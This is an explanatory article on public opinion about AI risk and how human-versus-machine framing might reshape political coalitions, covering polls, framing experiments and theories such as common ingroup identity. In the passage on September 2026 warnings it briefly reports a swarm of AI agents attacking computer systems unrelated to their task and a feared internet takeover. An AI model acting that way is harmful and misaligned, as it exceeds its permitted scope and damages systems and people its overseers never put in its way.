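# Public opinion on AI risk and how species-level framing shapes political coalitions

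## What public opinion on AI risk and species-level framing mean

Public opinion on AI risk covers which harms people fear from artificial intelligence, which they expect to happen, and what they want governments to do about them. These harms range from lost jobs and manipulative chatbots to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

Since 2023, many scientists, campaigners and company leaders have presented AI as a matter between humanity and machines. This framing appeals partly because it puts conservatives and progressives on the same side, and perhaps Americans and Chinese too. Some public figures have already joined across political lines. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of principles for keeping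 people in charge of AI.

It is much less clear whether ordinary voters come together like this, or whether their agreement changes elections or laws. People would have to take the threat seriously, feel that it puts them on the same side as their political opponents, care about it more than about what divides them, and then back the same measures. Hardly any study covers all of these steps, and a poll about fear of AI addresses only the first.

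### Worry, likelihood, priority and support

Reports on AI polls often conflate four attitudes, though a person can hold one without the others. Worry is a feeling, and it need not match how likely someone thinks a harm is. A nervous flyer, for example, worries about a crash while knowing that it is improbable. Belief that a harm is likely is a forecast. Issue priority is how high someone ranks AI among all the problems they care about. Support for a policy is a judgement about a remedy, and a person can favour safety tests for AI while rarely thinking about the subject.

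In a 2018 survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults separate questions about AI's risks, its management and its development (*Appendix B* of their report). About 28% put the chance of widespread harm from AI within ten years above 60%, and about 35% thought the harm would be severe or catastrophic if it came. 84% agreed that AI needs careful management, while 41% supported developing it and 22% were opposed. The figures predate ChatGPT by four years and are no guide to opinion today, but they show how easily one survey can support both alarming and calm headlines.

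Importance ratings are a poor measure of priority. Zhang and Dafoe also asked how important it was to manage each of thirteen AI problems, from biased hiring software to a system failure that might kill a tenth of humanity. For each problem, between 53% and 64% of respondents answered "very important". People who rate problems one at a time can call them all important without giving anything up. Their priorities show only when they have to rank issues against each other, and AI has tended to rank low. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but that people in five Western countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

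Claims about policy support need the most care, because the people who publish them often want the policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, released a poll alongside its call to prohibit superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all mental tasks. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also gives the underlying results: 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, and 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark's 95% appears to include everyone who did not choose the status quo, a much broader group than the 64%.

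### Emphasis frames and the four species-level appeals

An emphasis frame is a message that stresses one aspect of an issue so that people judge the issue by that aspect. For example, one speech about a new data centre might focus on construction jobs and another on electricity bills. Both may be accurate, yet listeners may come away with opposite views because each speech draws attention to a different consideration. Emphasis framing differs from rewording a fact, as when a surgeon cites a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate, because it also changes the information people receive. A researcher who finds an effect therefore cannot always tell whether the emphasis or the new information caused it.

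"Species-level framing" is a working term for emphasis frames that set humans as a whole against machines. It is not an established label in political science. Campaigners who use these frames talk about existential risk, losing control, or being "pro-human", and they seldom distinguish between the four appeals the term covers.

The best-known version of the extinction appeal is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". This is the most inclusive of the appeals because extinction would affect everyone, whatever their party or faith. But it requires people to believe that something unprecedented could happen.

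In the replacement appeal, humans may survive, but machines take their place. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked: "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" Later versions of the appeal include warnings about artificial caregivers and companions as well as artificial workers.

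The appeal to human control is about who decides. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* phrases it as "Humanity must remain in control." Engineers can at least try to meet this demand with off-switches and outside inspection, so people who build AI can make the appeal without calling for the work to end.

Dignity is the vaguest of the four. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, used the word when she signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, warning that "the pursuit of superintelligence threatens to undermine the very foundations of our common humanity". Even a perfectly safe and obedient machine could violate dignity, for instance by leaving people with nothing worthwhile to do. What dignity requires depends heavily on who is speaking. In a statement attached to the declaration, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, called work "an essential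 element of human dignity" and asked for stronger collective bargaining.

Someone who is unconcerned about extinction may care a great deal about replacement, so a result for one appeal may not hold for the others, and each needs to be tested separately.

Other common frames divide humans into opposing groups. In a corporate-power frame, the opponents are companies, and the complaint is about monopoly, bailouts or undue influence over regulators. A national-security frame sets one country against another, usually the United States against China, and can turn calls for caution into calls for speed. Frames about children set parents against firms whose products exploit the young. Jobs are the hardest issue to classify. In the 2023 open letter, the sentence just before the one about nonhuman minds reads: "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" A worker might see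 this as a threat to wages from employers or as a threat to humans' place in the world.

Real documents combine different appeals. The declaration that Bannon and Rice signed has clauses on human control, monopolies, children and legal liability, so a signature on it doesn't show which appeal persuaded the signer. Researchers would have to test the appeals separately to find out.

### How the extinction appeal reached the public

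The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. The sentence placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy and did not explain how extinction would happen, so people who disagreed on both could sign it. More than 300 people had signed when Fortune (2023) reported on it that day, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed. The center wanted to make it easier to speak about the most severe risks and to show worried experts how many others agreed with them.

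The statement clearly got experts and executives talking, but its effect on everyone else is doubtful. Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people ever searched the internet for "AI extinction", and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. Search counts are a crude measure, since people can be frightened of something without looking it up. There was also a reaction against the appeal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the 2023 statement, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he complained that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", with language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and that a backlash was inevitable. Amodei also uses species-level language in the same essay, writing that AI will "test who we are as a species".

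By then campaigners had begun to raise other concerns alongside extinction. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its call to prohibit superintelligence, which soon had almost 65,000 signatures. In the press release, Hardin listed economic displacement, the loss of liberties, dignity and control, national security, and lastly extinction.

The warnings of September 2026 came from the companies themselves. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both firms of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). A few days later, on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities because AI systems were increasingly building their successors and a swarm of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. *AI's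 most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, the calls for a slowdown were a bid for "regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop".

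Amodei's most concrete warning was about a swarm that could take over the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a warning about lost control, which is much closer to everyday experience than extinction. He also framed the issue in national terms, arguing that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. In November, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and attributed the risk to the choices of developers and governments. People polled after September 2026 may have heard AI developers ask for a slower pace, which matters when comparing their answers with earlier polls.

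### Reading the surveys and experiments

Pollsters recruit respondents mainly through probability panels and opt-in panels. For a probability panel, they invite people from randomly drawn addresses or telephone numbers, so almost every adult has a known chance of selection. For an opt-in panel, people volunteer, usually online and for a small reward, and the pollster weights their answers to match the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. Weighting may not correct for traits the pollster didn't measure. For example, people who answer online surveys for rewards may well be more comfortable with technology than their neighbours, which would bias polls about AI. Much of the polling by advocacy groups uses opt-in panels.

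The margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from random sampling. For a percentage *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when opinion splits evenly, at about plus or minus 3 percentage points (0.031) for a sample of 1,000. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), with 1,004 likely voters, is a typical case. If 350 of them were Republicans, the margin for Republicans alone would be about 5 points. The margin for the gap between Republicans and an equal number of Democrats would be more than 7 points, so a 5-point gap in such a poll may be due to chance. Weighting usually widens these margins further. The formula is only a rough guide for opt-in samples, because they are not drawn at random, and it does not account for leading questions in any kind of sample.

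A poll can show that people who fear AI also favour regulation, but not that the fear caused the preference. To test for causes, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, so the groups should differ only in what they read. Zhang and Dafoe ran an early experiment of this kind. All their respondents read that the United States and China were entering an AI arms race. A control group of about 500 read nothing more. Three other groups of about the same size each read one additional text, on keeping ahead of China, on the risk of war, or on what the researchers called common humanity.

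The common-humanity text had little measurable effect on opinion. Of those who read it, 51.2% agreed that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China on AI dangers, against 48.5% of the control group. The two groups were within half a percentage point of each other on spending more on military AI. With groups of 500, chance can produce a difference of about 6 points, so the experiment could not have distinguished a small effect from none. The text also expressed the common-humanity idea only weakly, because it shared its main paragraph with the war-risk text and differed only in the closing quotations, which were from Stephen Hawking on the fate of civilisation instead of Elon Musk on a third world war.

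Message tests often use a different design, called MaxDiff. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a list of eighteen. Each person saw fifteen sets and picked the most and least compelling message in each. Forcing people to choose separates messages that would all get high ratings if people saw them one at a time. It also shows how far apart the messages are, as well as their order. But the scores are relative to the other messages in the test, so a message can rank first even if it wouldn't persuade anyone to sign a petition.

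## Theories of how a human–machine divide could realign politics

Psychologists study when people stop treating another group as outsiders, which bears on whether a Democrat and a Republican who both fear AI would feel they are on the same side. Political theorists study the divisions around which parties and alliances form, and most of those who have written about AI expect humans to come into conflict with each other over whether to build it.

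### A wider "we"

The hope that machines could bring people together rests mainly on the common ingroup identity model, which the psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed. An ingroup is a group that a person counts as their own, and an outgroup is one that they don't. Marilynn Brewer's *The Psychology of Prejudice* (1999) traces part of the idea to Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1954 of "concentric loyalties". Allport thought loyalty to a family, profession or religion was compatible with loyalty to a nation or to humankind.

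Applied to AI, the model starts with people who sort each other by party and favour their own side, more out of extra warmth towards insiders than hatred of outsiders. When machines appear as a new outgroup, the contrast makes people think of themselves as humans. A Republican who does so now counts Democrats as insiders too and extends to them some of the warmth once kept for other Republicans, which shrinks the bias between the parties. In the original model an outgroup is optional, because a shared goal or a reminder of an existing shared membership can also lead people to count more others as insiders.

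In *Reducing Intergroup Bias* (1989), Gaertner, Mann and colleagues tested the central step on 360 undergraduates. Teams of three ranked ten items salvaged from an imaginary plane crash by their value for survival. The experimenters then paired the teams. In some pairs, the two teams merged, and the six students sat in alternating seats, chose a new name and agreed on one ranking. In others, the teams sat apart, kept their names and competed for entry to a $10 lottery. In the remaining pairs, all six students worked as individuals.

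Afterwards the students rated each other from 1 to 7 on qualities such as honesty and likeability. Where the teams had stayed separate, students rated their own teammates 0.49 points above the others, on average. In the merged groups the gap was 0.17, mainly because students gave higher ratings to members of the other original team. Students who had worked as individuals also showed a smaller gap, of 0.27, but mostly because they rated their former teammates lower. The merged groups were also fairer in choosing a leader. Among students who didn't vote for themselves, 37% in the merged groups voted for an original teammate, against 53% where the teams stayed separate. Random voting would have given 40%.

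The merged groups differed from the others in several ways at once. Their members cooperated, believed that they were competing against six students elsewhere on campus, and were told that they had won before they were asked to rate anyone. Gaertner and colleagues acknowledged this, and pointed to an earlier study in which changing the seating plan alone had reduced bias in votes for a leader. Still, a campaigner who presents machines as the rival would need to know how much an outside rival reduces bias, and their experiment cannot isolate that effect. It also tested loyalties that were only minutes old, whereas many people have supported a party for decades.

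Merging two groups can change whom people help as well as how they rate each other. In *Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior*, Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants could offer to put up posters for a sick student. People who still saw two groups offered to put up 4.83 posters for a member of their own group and 2.25 for an outsider. After a merger, the figures were 3.08 and 3.92. The bias disappeared, but the average amount of help hardly changed, because former insiders lost about as much as former outsiders gained. Dovidio and colleagues also warn that warmer attitudes do not always lead to action. For example, contact between groups improves attitudes more reliably than it raises support for policies to help minorities.

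A wider identity is also hard to maintain when everyday life keeps reminding people of the narrower one. Many people prefer to hold both, and Dovidio and colleagues found that minorities favour this dual identity while majorities favour a single shared one. In one of their experiments, White students at Colgate University watched an interview with a Black student. They expressed the least prejudice against Black people when he called himself primarily a Colgate student. When he called himself a Black Colgate student, their prejudice was no lower than when he called himself primarily a Black person. This could cause trouble in a "pro-human" alliance, because trade unions and churches would join with their own identities, which some of their partners may want them to set aside.

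Brewer doubts that a group as large as humankind can command much loyalty. On her theory of optimal distinctiveness, people want both to belong and to stand out, and relatively small groups satisfy both wishes best. Machines might make humankind more distinctive by giving it an outgroup for the first time, but only if people saw them as one group. People tend to group others who look alike, are close together or share a fate, and a warehouse robot has little of this in common with a chatbot or a program that scores loan applications. Each machine also belongs to a company, so someone who resents the machine may blame its owners.

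### Scarce jobs and human rivals

Realistic group conflict theory supports a less hopeful forecast. Its forerunner William Sumner argued in 1906 that groups fighting over scarce resources become loyal to their own members and hostile to outsiders. Muzafer Sherif and others later developed the theory, which holds that competition over resources or power, whether real or imagined, leads to hostility.

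If AI removes jobs, the people who lose them will compete with other people for the work that remains. A translator who loses work to software and retrains as a teaching assistant will compete with other applicants, some younger or from abroad, rather than with the software. In that case, the theory predicts more hostility between humans. It predicts solidarity only if workers see the machines themselves as their rivals, a possibility psychologists have tested in experiments about robot workforces.

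Psychologists also distinguish two kinds of threat. A realistic threat endangers a group's jobs, safety or power, and a symbolic threat endangers its values or identity. AI can pose both. Extinction would be a realistic threat to everyone, but job losses would fall unevenly, so a plumber may have little reason to share an illustrator's alarm. The idea that machines might make human effort pointless is a symbolic threat that also affects people whose jobs are safe, but they may disagree about what gives human life its worth, and therefore about what needs protecting.

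Sherif believed that groups in conflict would cooperate if they shared a goal or a threat. Brewer objects that this works best within a group whose members already trust each other. Groups without that trust notice its absence more when they have to depend on each other, and a common threat may lead them to look for a scapegoat. Something like this happened when AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, and David Sacks raised the possibility of an election-season plot. Two parties could come to fear AI and still accuse each other of serving the companies that build it.

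Brewer's evidence also counts against Sumner's stronger claim that love of one's own group and hatred of others grow together. In a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, almost all rated themselves above their neighbours, but the correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was about zero. Black South Africans who identified more strongly with their own group were more prejudiced against Afrikaners, with whom they saw themselves in conflict, but not against English-speaking Whites. So a campaign could make people fonder of humanity without making them hostile to machines, and people could dislike machines without feeling any closer to their political opponents.

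### Up-wingers, down-wingers and the artilect war

The oldest of the political theories comes from Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian futurist who renamed himself FM-2030. Bidoun's *The Future Takes Forever* quotes a slogan for his 1973 manifesto, *Up-Wingers*: "Neither Right nor Left — I am Up." Up-wingers, he wrote, accept "no human predicament as permanent" and look to technology to overcome scarcity and death. His division set a few futurists against nearly everyone else. Thomas notes in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* that FM-2030 counted conservatives, liberals and left-wing radicals alike as "down", because they all took the human condition as given.

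Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, suggested in Project Syndicate's *The Future of Ideological Conflict* (2012) that attitudes to risk could reinvent the distinction between left and right. In an interview with the Breakthrough Institute, *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, he described the left as an uneasy alliance of technocrats, who want experts to run things, and communitarians, who want communities to. The right combines libertarians with traditionalists. Fuller expects the technocrats and libertarians to form an up wing that treats risk as an opportunity, and the communitarians and traditionalists to form a down wing that wants limits. On AI, this would ally state planners with venture capitalists against community organisers and priests.

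Fuller conceded that writing an up-wing manifesto would be much easier than winning elections with one. Rich libertarians were trying to escape government control, while progressive technocrats still depended on unions. The forecast also assumes that people have the same attitude to all technological risks. Fuller's examples include genetically modified food and space travel, but someone can favour both and still want superintelligence banned.

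*A New Political Compass*, Dan Zimmer's essay for Noema magazine, places the Future of Life Institute on the Up side, with those who want technology to free life from its biological limits, but the institute campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

Zimmer, a political scientist at Stanford, divides the sides differently from Fuller, arguing that the old left and right both put human welfare first, while Up and Down both put life as a whole first. The Up side sees life as a kind of information processing that could continue in computers and spread through space, and the Down side sees it as a web of ecosystems that humans should stop disturbing. People who still put humans first, whether they lean left or right, fall outside this axis.

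The two schemes therefore give "down" quite different meanings. Fuller's example of down-wing thinking is the Pope's environmentalism, but Catholics traditionally give humans a special rank in creation, which Zimmer's Down side denies. A species-level appeal fits neither of Zimmer's wings, though it might rally left-wing and right-wing humanists against both. Zimmer wants a less combative coalition, in which humanists join moderates from both wings and could resist the extremes. He says little about how many voters hold any of these views, and Thomas admits that people on the down side rarely use the name.

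Zimmer also quotes Steve Bannon's complaint that technology magnates see an ordinary person as "just a digital serf". Bannon appeals to people as human beings, but the enemies he names are also human, which fits realistic group conflict theory better than an account in which machines are the outgroup.

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, forecast that brain-like computers would become the main issue in global politics. His later paper *The Artilect War* names the opposing camps in a conflict over "artilects" (artificial intellects), machines with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. Cosmists want to build artilects as the next step in evolution, while Terrans want to prevent this because artilects might wipe humans out. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and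 the Terrans regard them as no better than Cosmists.

De Garis expects the conflict to grow in stages. Household robots get smarter every year, until people ask whether there should be a limit. Political parties form around this question. Sabotage and assassinations follow, then the Terrans strike first because they fear the machines will soon be too strong to defeat, and billions of people die in the war.

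De Garis bases his prediction of an even and bitter split on his own talks, where between 40% and 60% of the audience usually voted to build artilects (godlike machines) despite the risk. People who attend such talks are not a representative sample of the public. He also noticed that most of them were highly ambivalent, which suggests that few would fight for either side. He estimates the death toll by extending a trend line from the Napoleonic Wars through the two world wars. He also expects rivalry between the United States and China to keep both defence ministries building smarter machines, but in that case the fighting might well be between countries rather than between supporters and opponents of artilects.

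The forecast does show a weakness in appeals to the species. In it, the Terrans plan to kill millions of humans to save humanity. A campaign to defend humankind will have human opponents as long as some people are building the threatening machines.

### A line through both American parties

In *AIPolitics 18*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders describes a less dramatic split that he could already see in May 2026. A political cleavage is a lasting division among voters around which parties and alliances form. Saunders argues that the main American cleavage in 1960 was economic, between labour and capital. Cultural issues gradually shifted it, and by 2024 it separated socially liberal cosmopolitans from socially conservative populists. Education had become the best single predictor of a voter's side.

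AI cuts across this division. Saunders places Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Bernie Sanders, an independent senator allied with the Democrats, among AI's opponents, along with the Republicans Josh Hawley and Bannon. Its supporters include Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, and JD Vance, Trump's vice-president. Saunders applies the map only to politicians, donors and policy experts, because voters rank AI far below inflation or health care.

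Even these people have not developed a shared programme against their common enemy. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, and Hawley both attack the power of large technology companies. Khan went to court to stop mergers, while Hawley's bills would ban TikTok and change Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Saunders finds their rhetoric much more similar than their policies.

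Saunders also expects voters to divide over AI in the way that Saunders and Alan Abramowitz described in earlier work. In their account, many voters already held consistent views, and they moved to the party that matched those views once its leaders had made their positions clear. This gives voters a larger part than Edward Carmines and James Stimson did in 1989, when they argued that party leaders took opposite sides on race after 1964 and voters followed.

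For that to happen, voters need settled views on AI, which they probably lack, since few of them rank the issue highly. The parties also need to offer a choice. On Saunders's own map, each party is divided, so a voter who wants AI restrained cannot get this by switching parties. These divisions could keep AI from becoming an issue in general elections for years.

A human–machine divide might still make politics less bitter. Brewer reviews the work of many social scientists who argued that overlapping divisions make societies more tolerant, because an opponent in one dispute is an ally in another. She adds that people have to notice the overlap for this to happen. A Republican who thinks of their own side as "conservatives who distrust AI" still sees Democrats who distrust AI as outsiders.

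### Cues from party leaders

According to the theory of partisan cues, the existing parties will absorb AI as they have other new issues. A partisan cue is a signal from a party or its leaders about what position supporters should take. Voters may follow it out of loyalty, or because they reasonably guess that their party shares their values. In *Follow the Leader?*, Lenz compared people's views before and after campaigns, wars and disasters. He found that voters seldom switched to the politician who agreed with them on a prominent issue, and that they often chose a politician first and adopted the policy views afterwards. *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* cites an experiment by Seth Hill and Gregory Huber in which people who learned how the parties had voted in Congress moved their opinions closer to those of their party's legislators.

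One theory is that the parties may agree about AI only because their leaders haven't yet taken sides. *How New Issues Become Polarized* surveyed American legislators and studied cases of early AI lawmaking. It found broad support in both parties, even for fairly controversial regulation, and attributed this partly to the lack of established cues about which side to take. It also examined four things that could end the agreement: rival definitions of the problem, disputes over which policy tools to use, the arrival of interest groups, and the choice of institution to handle the issue. For example, if one party comes to treat AI mainly as a source of discrimination and the other as a weapon against China, their supporters may stop agreeing about regulation.

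Party cues have limited influence on voters. *Do voters follow?* surveyed Norwegians in four waves around a 2014 government proposal to ban street begging. Party cues had a modest effect as the issue became prominent, but when a party reversed its position, its voters did not automatically follow. Leaders may find it easier to shape opinion on AI while most people care little about it. Cues also need to be clear, but Hawley and Vance give Republicans opposite ones.

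The evidence so far is mixed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a 65-point partisan gap on whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on AI regulation, but this was the smallest gap among the issues it tested. Because the question named both politicians, the answers may reflect loyalty to them more than opinions about AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports a survey in which Trump voters in Republican states favoured candidates who would regulate AI companies, although Republican leaders had twice tried to block state AI laws. If the finding holds up, these voters have not followed their leaders on this issue.

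Cue theory also suggests a different explanation for alliances like the one between Bannon and Susan Rice. Their followers may accept a "pro-human" position because a leader they trust endorsed it, regardless of how they feel about humanity. Such an alliance could collapse as soon as one of the leaders left. To distinguish this from a real change of identity, researchers would have to show people the same message with and without the leaders' names.

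Democrats and Republicans could end up on opposite sides of AI under either Saunders's theory or cue theory. Researchers could distinguish between the theories by surveying the same voters repeatedly to see whether they change their party or their opinion of AI.

| Theory | What researchers should observe if it is right |
|---|---|
| Common ingroup identity | People who think of machines as an outgroup feel warmer towards supporters of the other party. |
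| Realistic group conflict | People who fear for their jobs turn against whichever group they see as competing for the remaining work. |
| Fuller's up and down wings | Views on AI match views on other risky technologies, and predict votes better than left and right do. |
| Zimmer's compass | Technologists and ecologists clash inside both left and right, while people who put humans first side with neither. |
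| De Garis's Cosmists and Terrans | Parties form for and against building superintelligence, and their conflict turns violent. |
| Saunders's cleavage argument | Once the parties take distinct positions, voters with firm views on AI move to the party that shares them. |
| Partisan cues | Once leaders take sides, voters keep their party and change their views on AI. |

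## How many people fear AI, and how high they rank it

A human–machine divide can reshape politics only if many people see AI as a danger and care about it as much as they do about older disputes. By autumn 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI worried them, but very few named it as a top issue.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters surveyed people soon after Amodei and other company leaders called for a slowdown in mid-September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported the highest figure, with 73% of American adults very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. The poll covered 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care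 Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

In a Politico poll conducted online from 13 to 15 September, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% chose "almost certain", 20% a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, or 63% in all. Of those who voted in 2024, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's chose one of these three answers.

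Other polls from the same weeks had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of public warnings, found similar concern in Britain.

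It is less clear how much of this fear was new. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a rapid rise in concern in the United States. Gallup (2026), in its yearly survey with Bentley University, found that Americans' views of AI had worsened after improving for two years. But when Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, 53% expected more harm, about the same share as in March. The September warnings may have made people more afraid of a catastrophe without changing what they expected for themselves.

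Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. This is a problem for anyone who wants to set humanity against machines, because about half the public sees other people as the greater danger. The result is consistent with the CBS finding, since people can fear both but had to choose one here.

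People also distrust the companies that issued the warnings. Of Quinnipiac's respondents, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful. Some people evidently distrust these executives in general but think they are sincere about the risk of extinction.

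### Why the numbers differ

"Concerned" is the vaguest word pollsters use. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, pointed out in a study of American opinion that people could take it to mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is even easier to agree with, since even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can truthfully say yes.

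A question about risk is closer to a question about probability, but "moderate" has no fixed meaning and might mean 5% to one respondent and 40% to another. Counting only the answers "significant" and "almost certain" lowers Politico's figure from 63% to 37%.

Asking whether extinction is "likely" is a still stricter test. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled from 29 May to 3 June thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The poll took place more than three months before the September warnings, so the difference from the later polls may partly reflect a real change in opinion.

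Some survey questions include a condition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that half of Americans thought it "very likely" that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who fully expects safeguards can agree with this without being worried, and "significant harm" includes outcomes much less severe than extinction.

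The effect of wording is easiest to see in spring 2023, when two organisations asked about extinction within weeks of each other. YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, and that 44% thought it very or somewhat likely to do so. Its questions set no time limit, so people could have been thinking of the distant future. Rethink Priorities then questioned 2,444 adults online and adjusted the results to match the population. It set a limit of ten years in one question and fifty in another, and in a third asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list.

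| What people had to say | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026, in The Express Tribune | 63% |
| The risk is significant or almost certain | Same poll | 37% |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
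| They are concerned that AI might end the human race | YouGov, spring 2023, in Rethink Priorities | 46% |
| AI is very or somewhat likely to cause extinction | YouGov, spring 2023, in Rethink Priorities | 44% |
| Extinction by AI within 50 years is at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
| Extinction by AI within 10 years is at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
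| AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |

So in a single spring, a journalist could have reported that either 46% or 4% of Americans feared extinction by AI. The two organisations recruited their respondents differently, which may explain some of the gap, but Rethink Priorities' three figures come from the same people, so recruitment can't explain the differences among them.

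In 2023, 4% of respondents chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% chose nuclear war and more chose an asteroid than AI. Because the question asked only for the most likely cause, someone who saw a 30% chance of extinction by AI would still have picked nuclear war if it seemed more probable. The 96% who didn't choose AI may therefore still have considered it a danger.

Comparing answers to different questions over time can also mislead. Comparing YouGov's 44% from 2023 with The Argument's 27% from 2026 suggests that belief in extinction by AI dropped by more than a third, but comparing YouGov's 46% who were concerned with Quinnipiac's 73% suggests that fear rose by more than half. Attitudes to AI did become more negative over these years, so a rise is more plausible than a fall, but neither comparison can show how large it was.

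Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many who chose the pause in Politico's poll might have preferred a slowdown, which would also fit the CBS result.

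### How high people rank AI

The Argument polled voters about both extinction from AI and their priorities. Only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction from AI was likely but did not rank AI in their top two.

The published figures imply that only about 2% of voters both think extinction likely and rank AI in their top two, since 27% think extinction likely and 25% think so without ranking AI highly. So about 7% of the people who expect extinction rank AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes both percentages rough, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make people hardly more likely to treat it as a priority. The figures also suggest that most of the voters who do rank AI highly, perhaps two thirds, have some other reason.

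However, the headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because the list was limited to two issues and a voter who ranks AI third would not list it. Other polls use different tests, and AI's standing varies enormously between them.

AI ranks lowest when people have to name issues themselves. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by telephone to name the most important problem facing the country. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned computers or technology, while 28% named the government or poor leadership and 28% an economic problem. The figure for technology had not exceeded 1% in any month that year. In the same month, Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026) reported which issues voters most wanted candidates to discuss, and AI was not among the answers given by at least 4% of voters.

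Listing AI as an option raises its ranking only a little when people have to choose among issues. The polling firm Blue Rose Research placed it 29th of 39. Congressional staff also thought AI was a low priority for voters. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers in April which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterm elections, 93% chose inflation and 6% chose AI or data centres. Democratic and Republican staffers barely differed on either issue. Legislators whose staff think this way have little electoral reason to spend time on AI.

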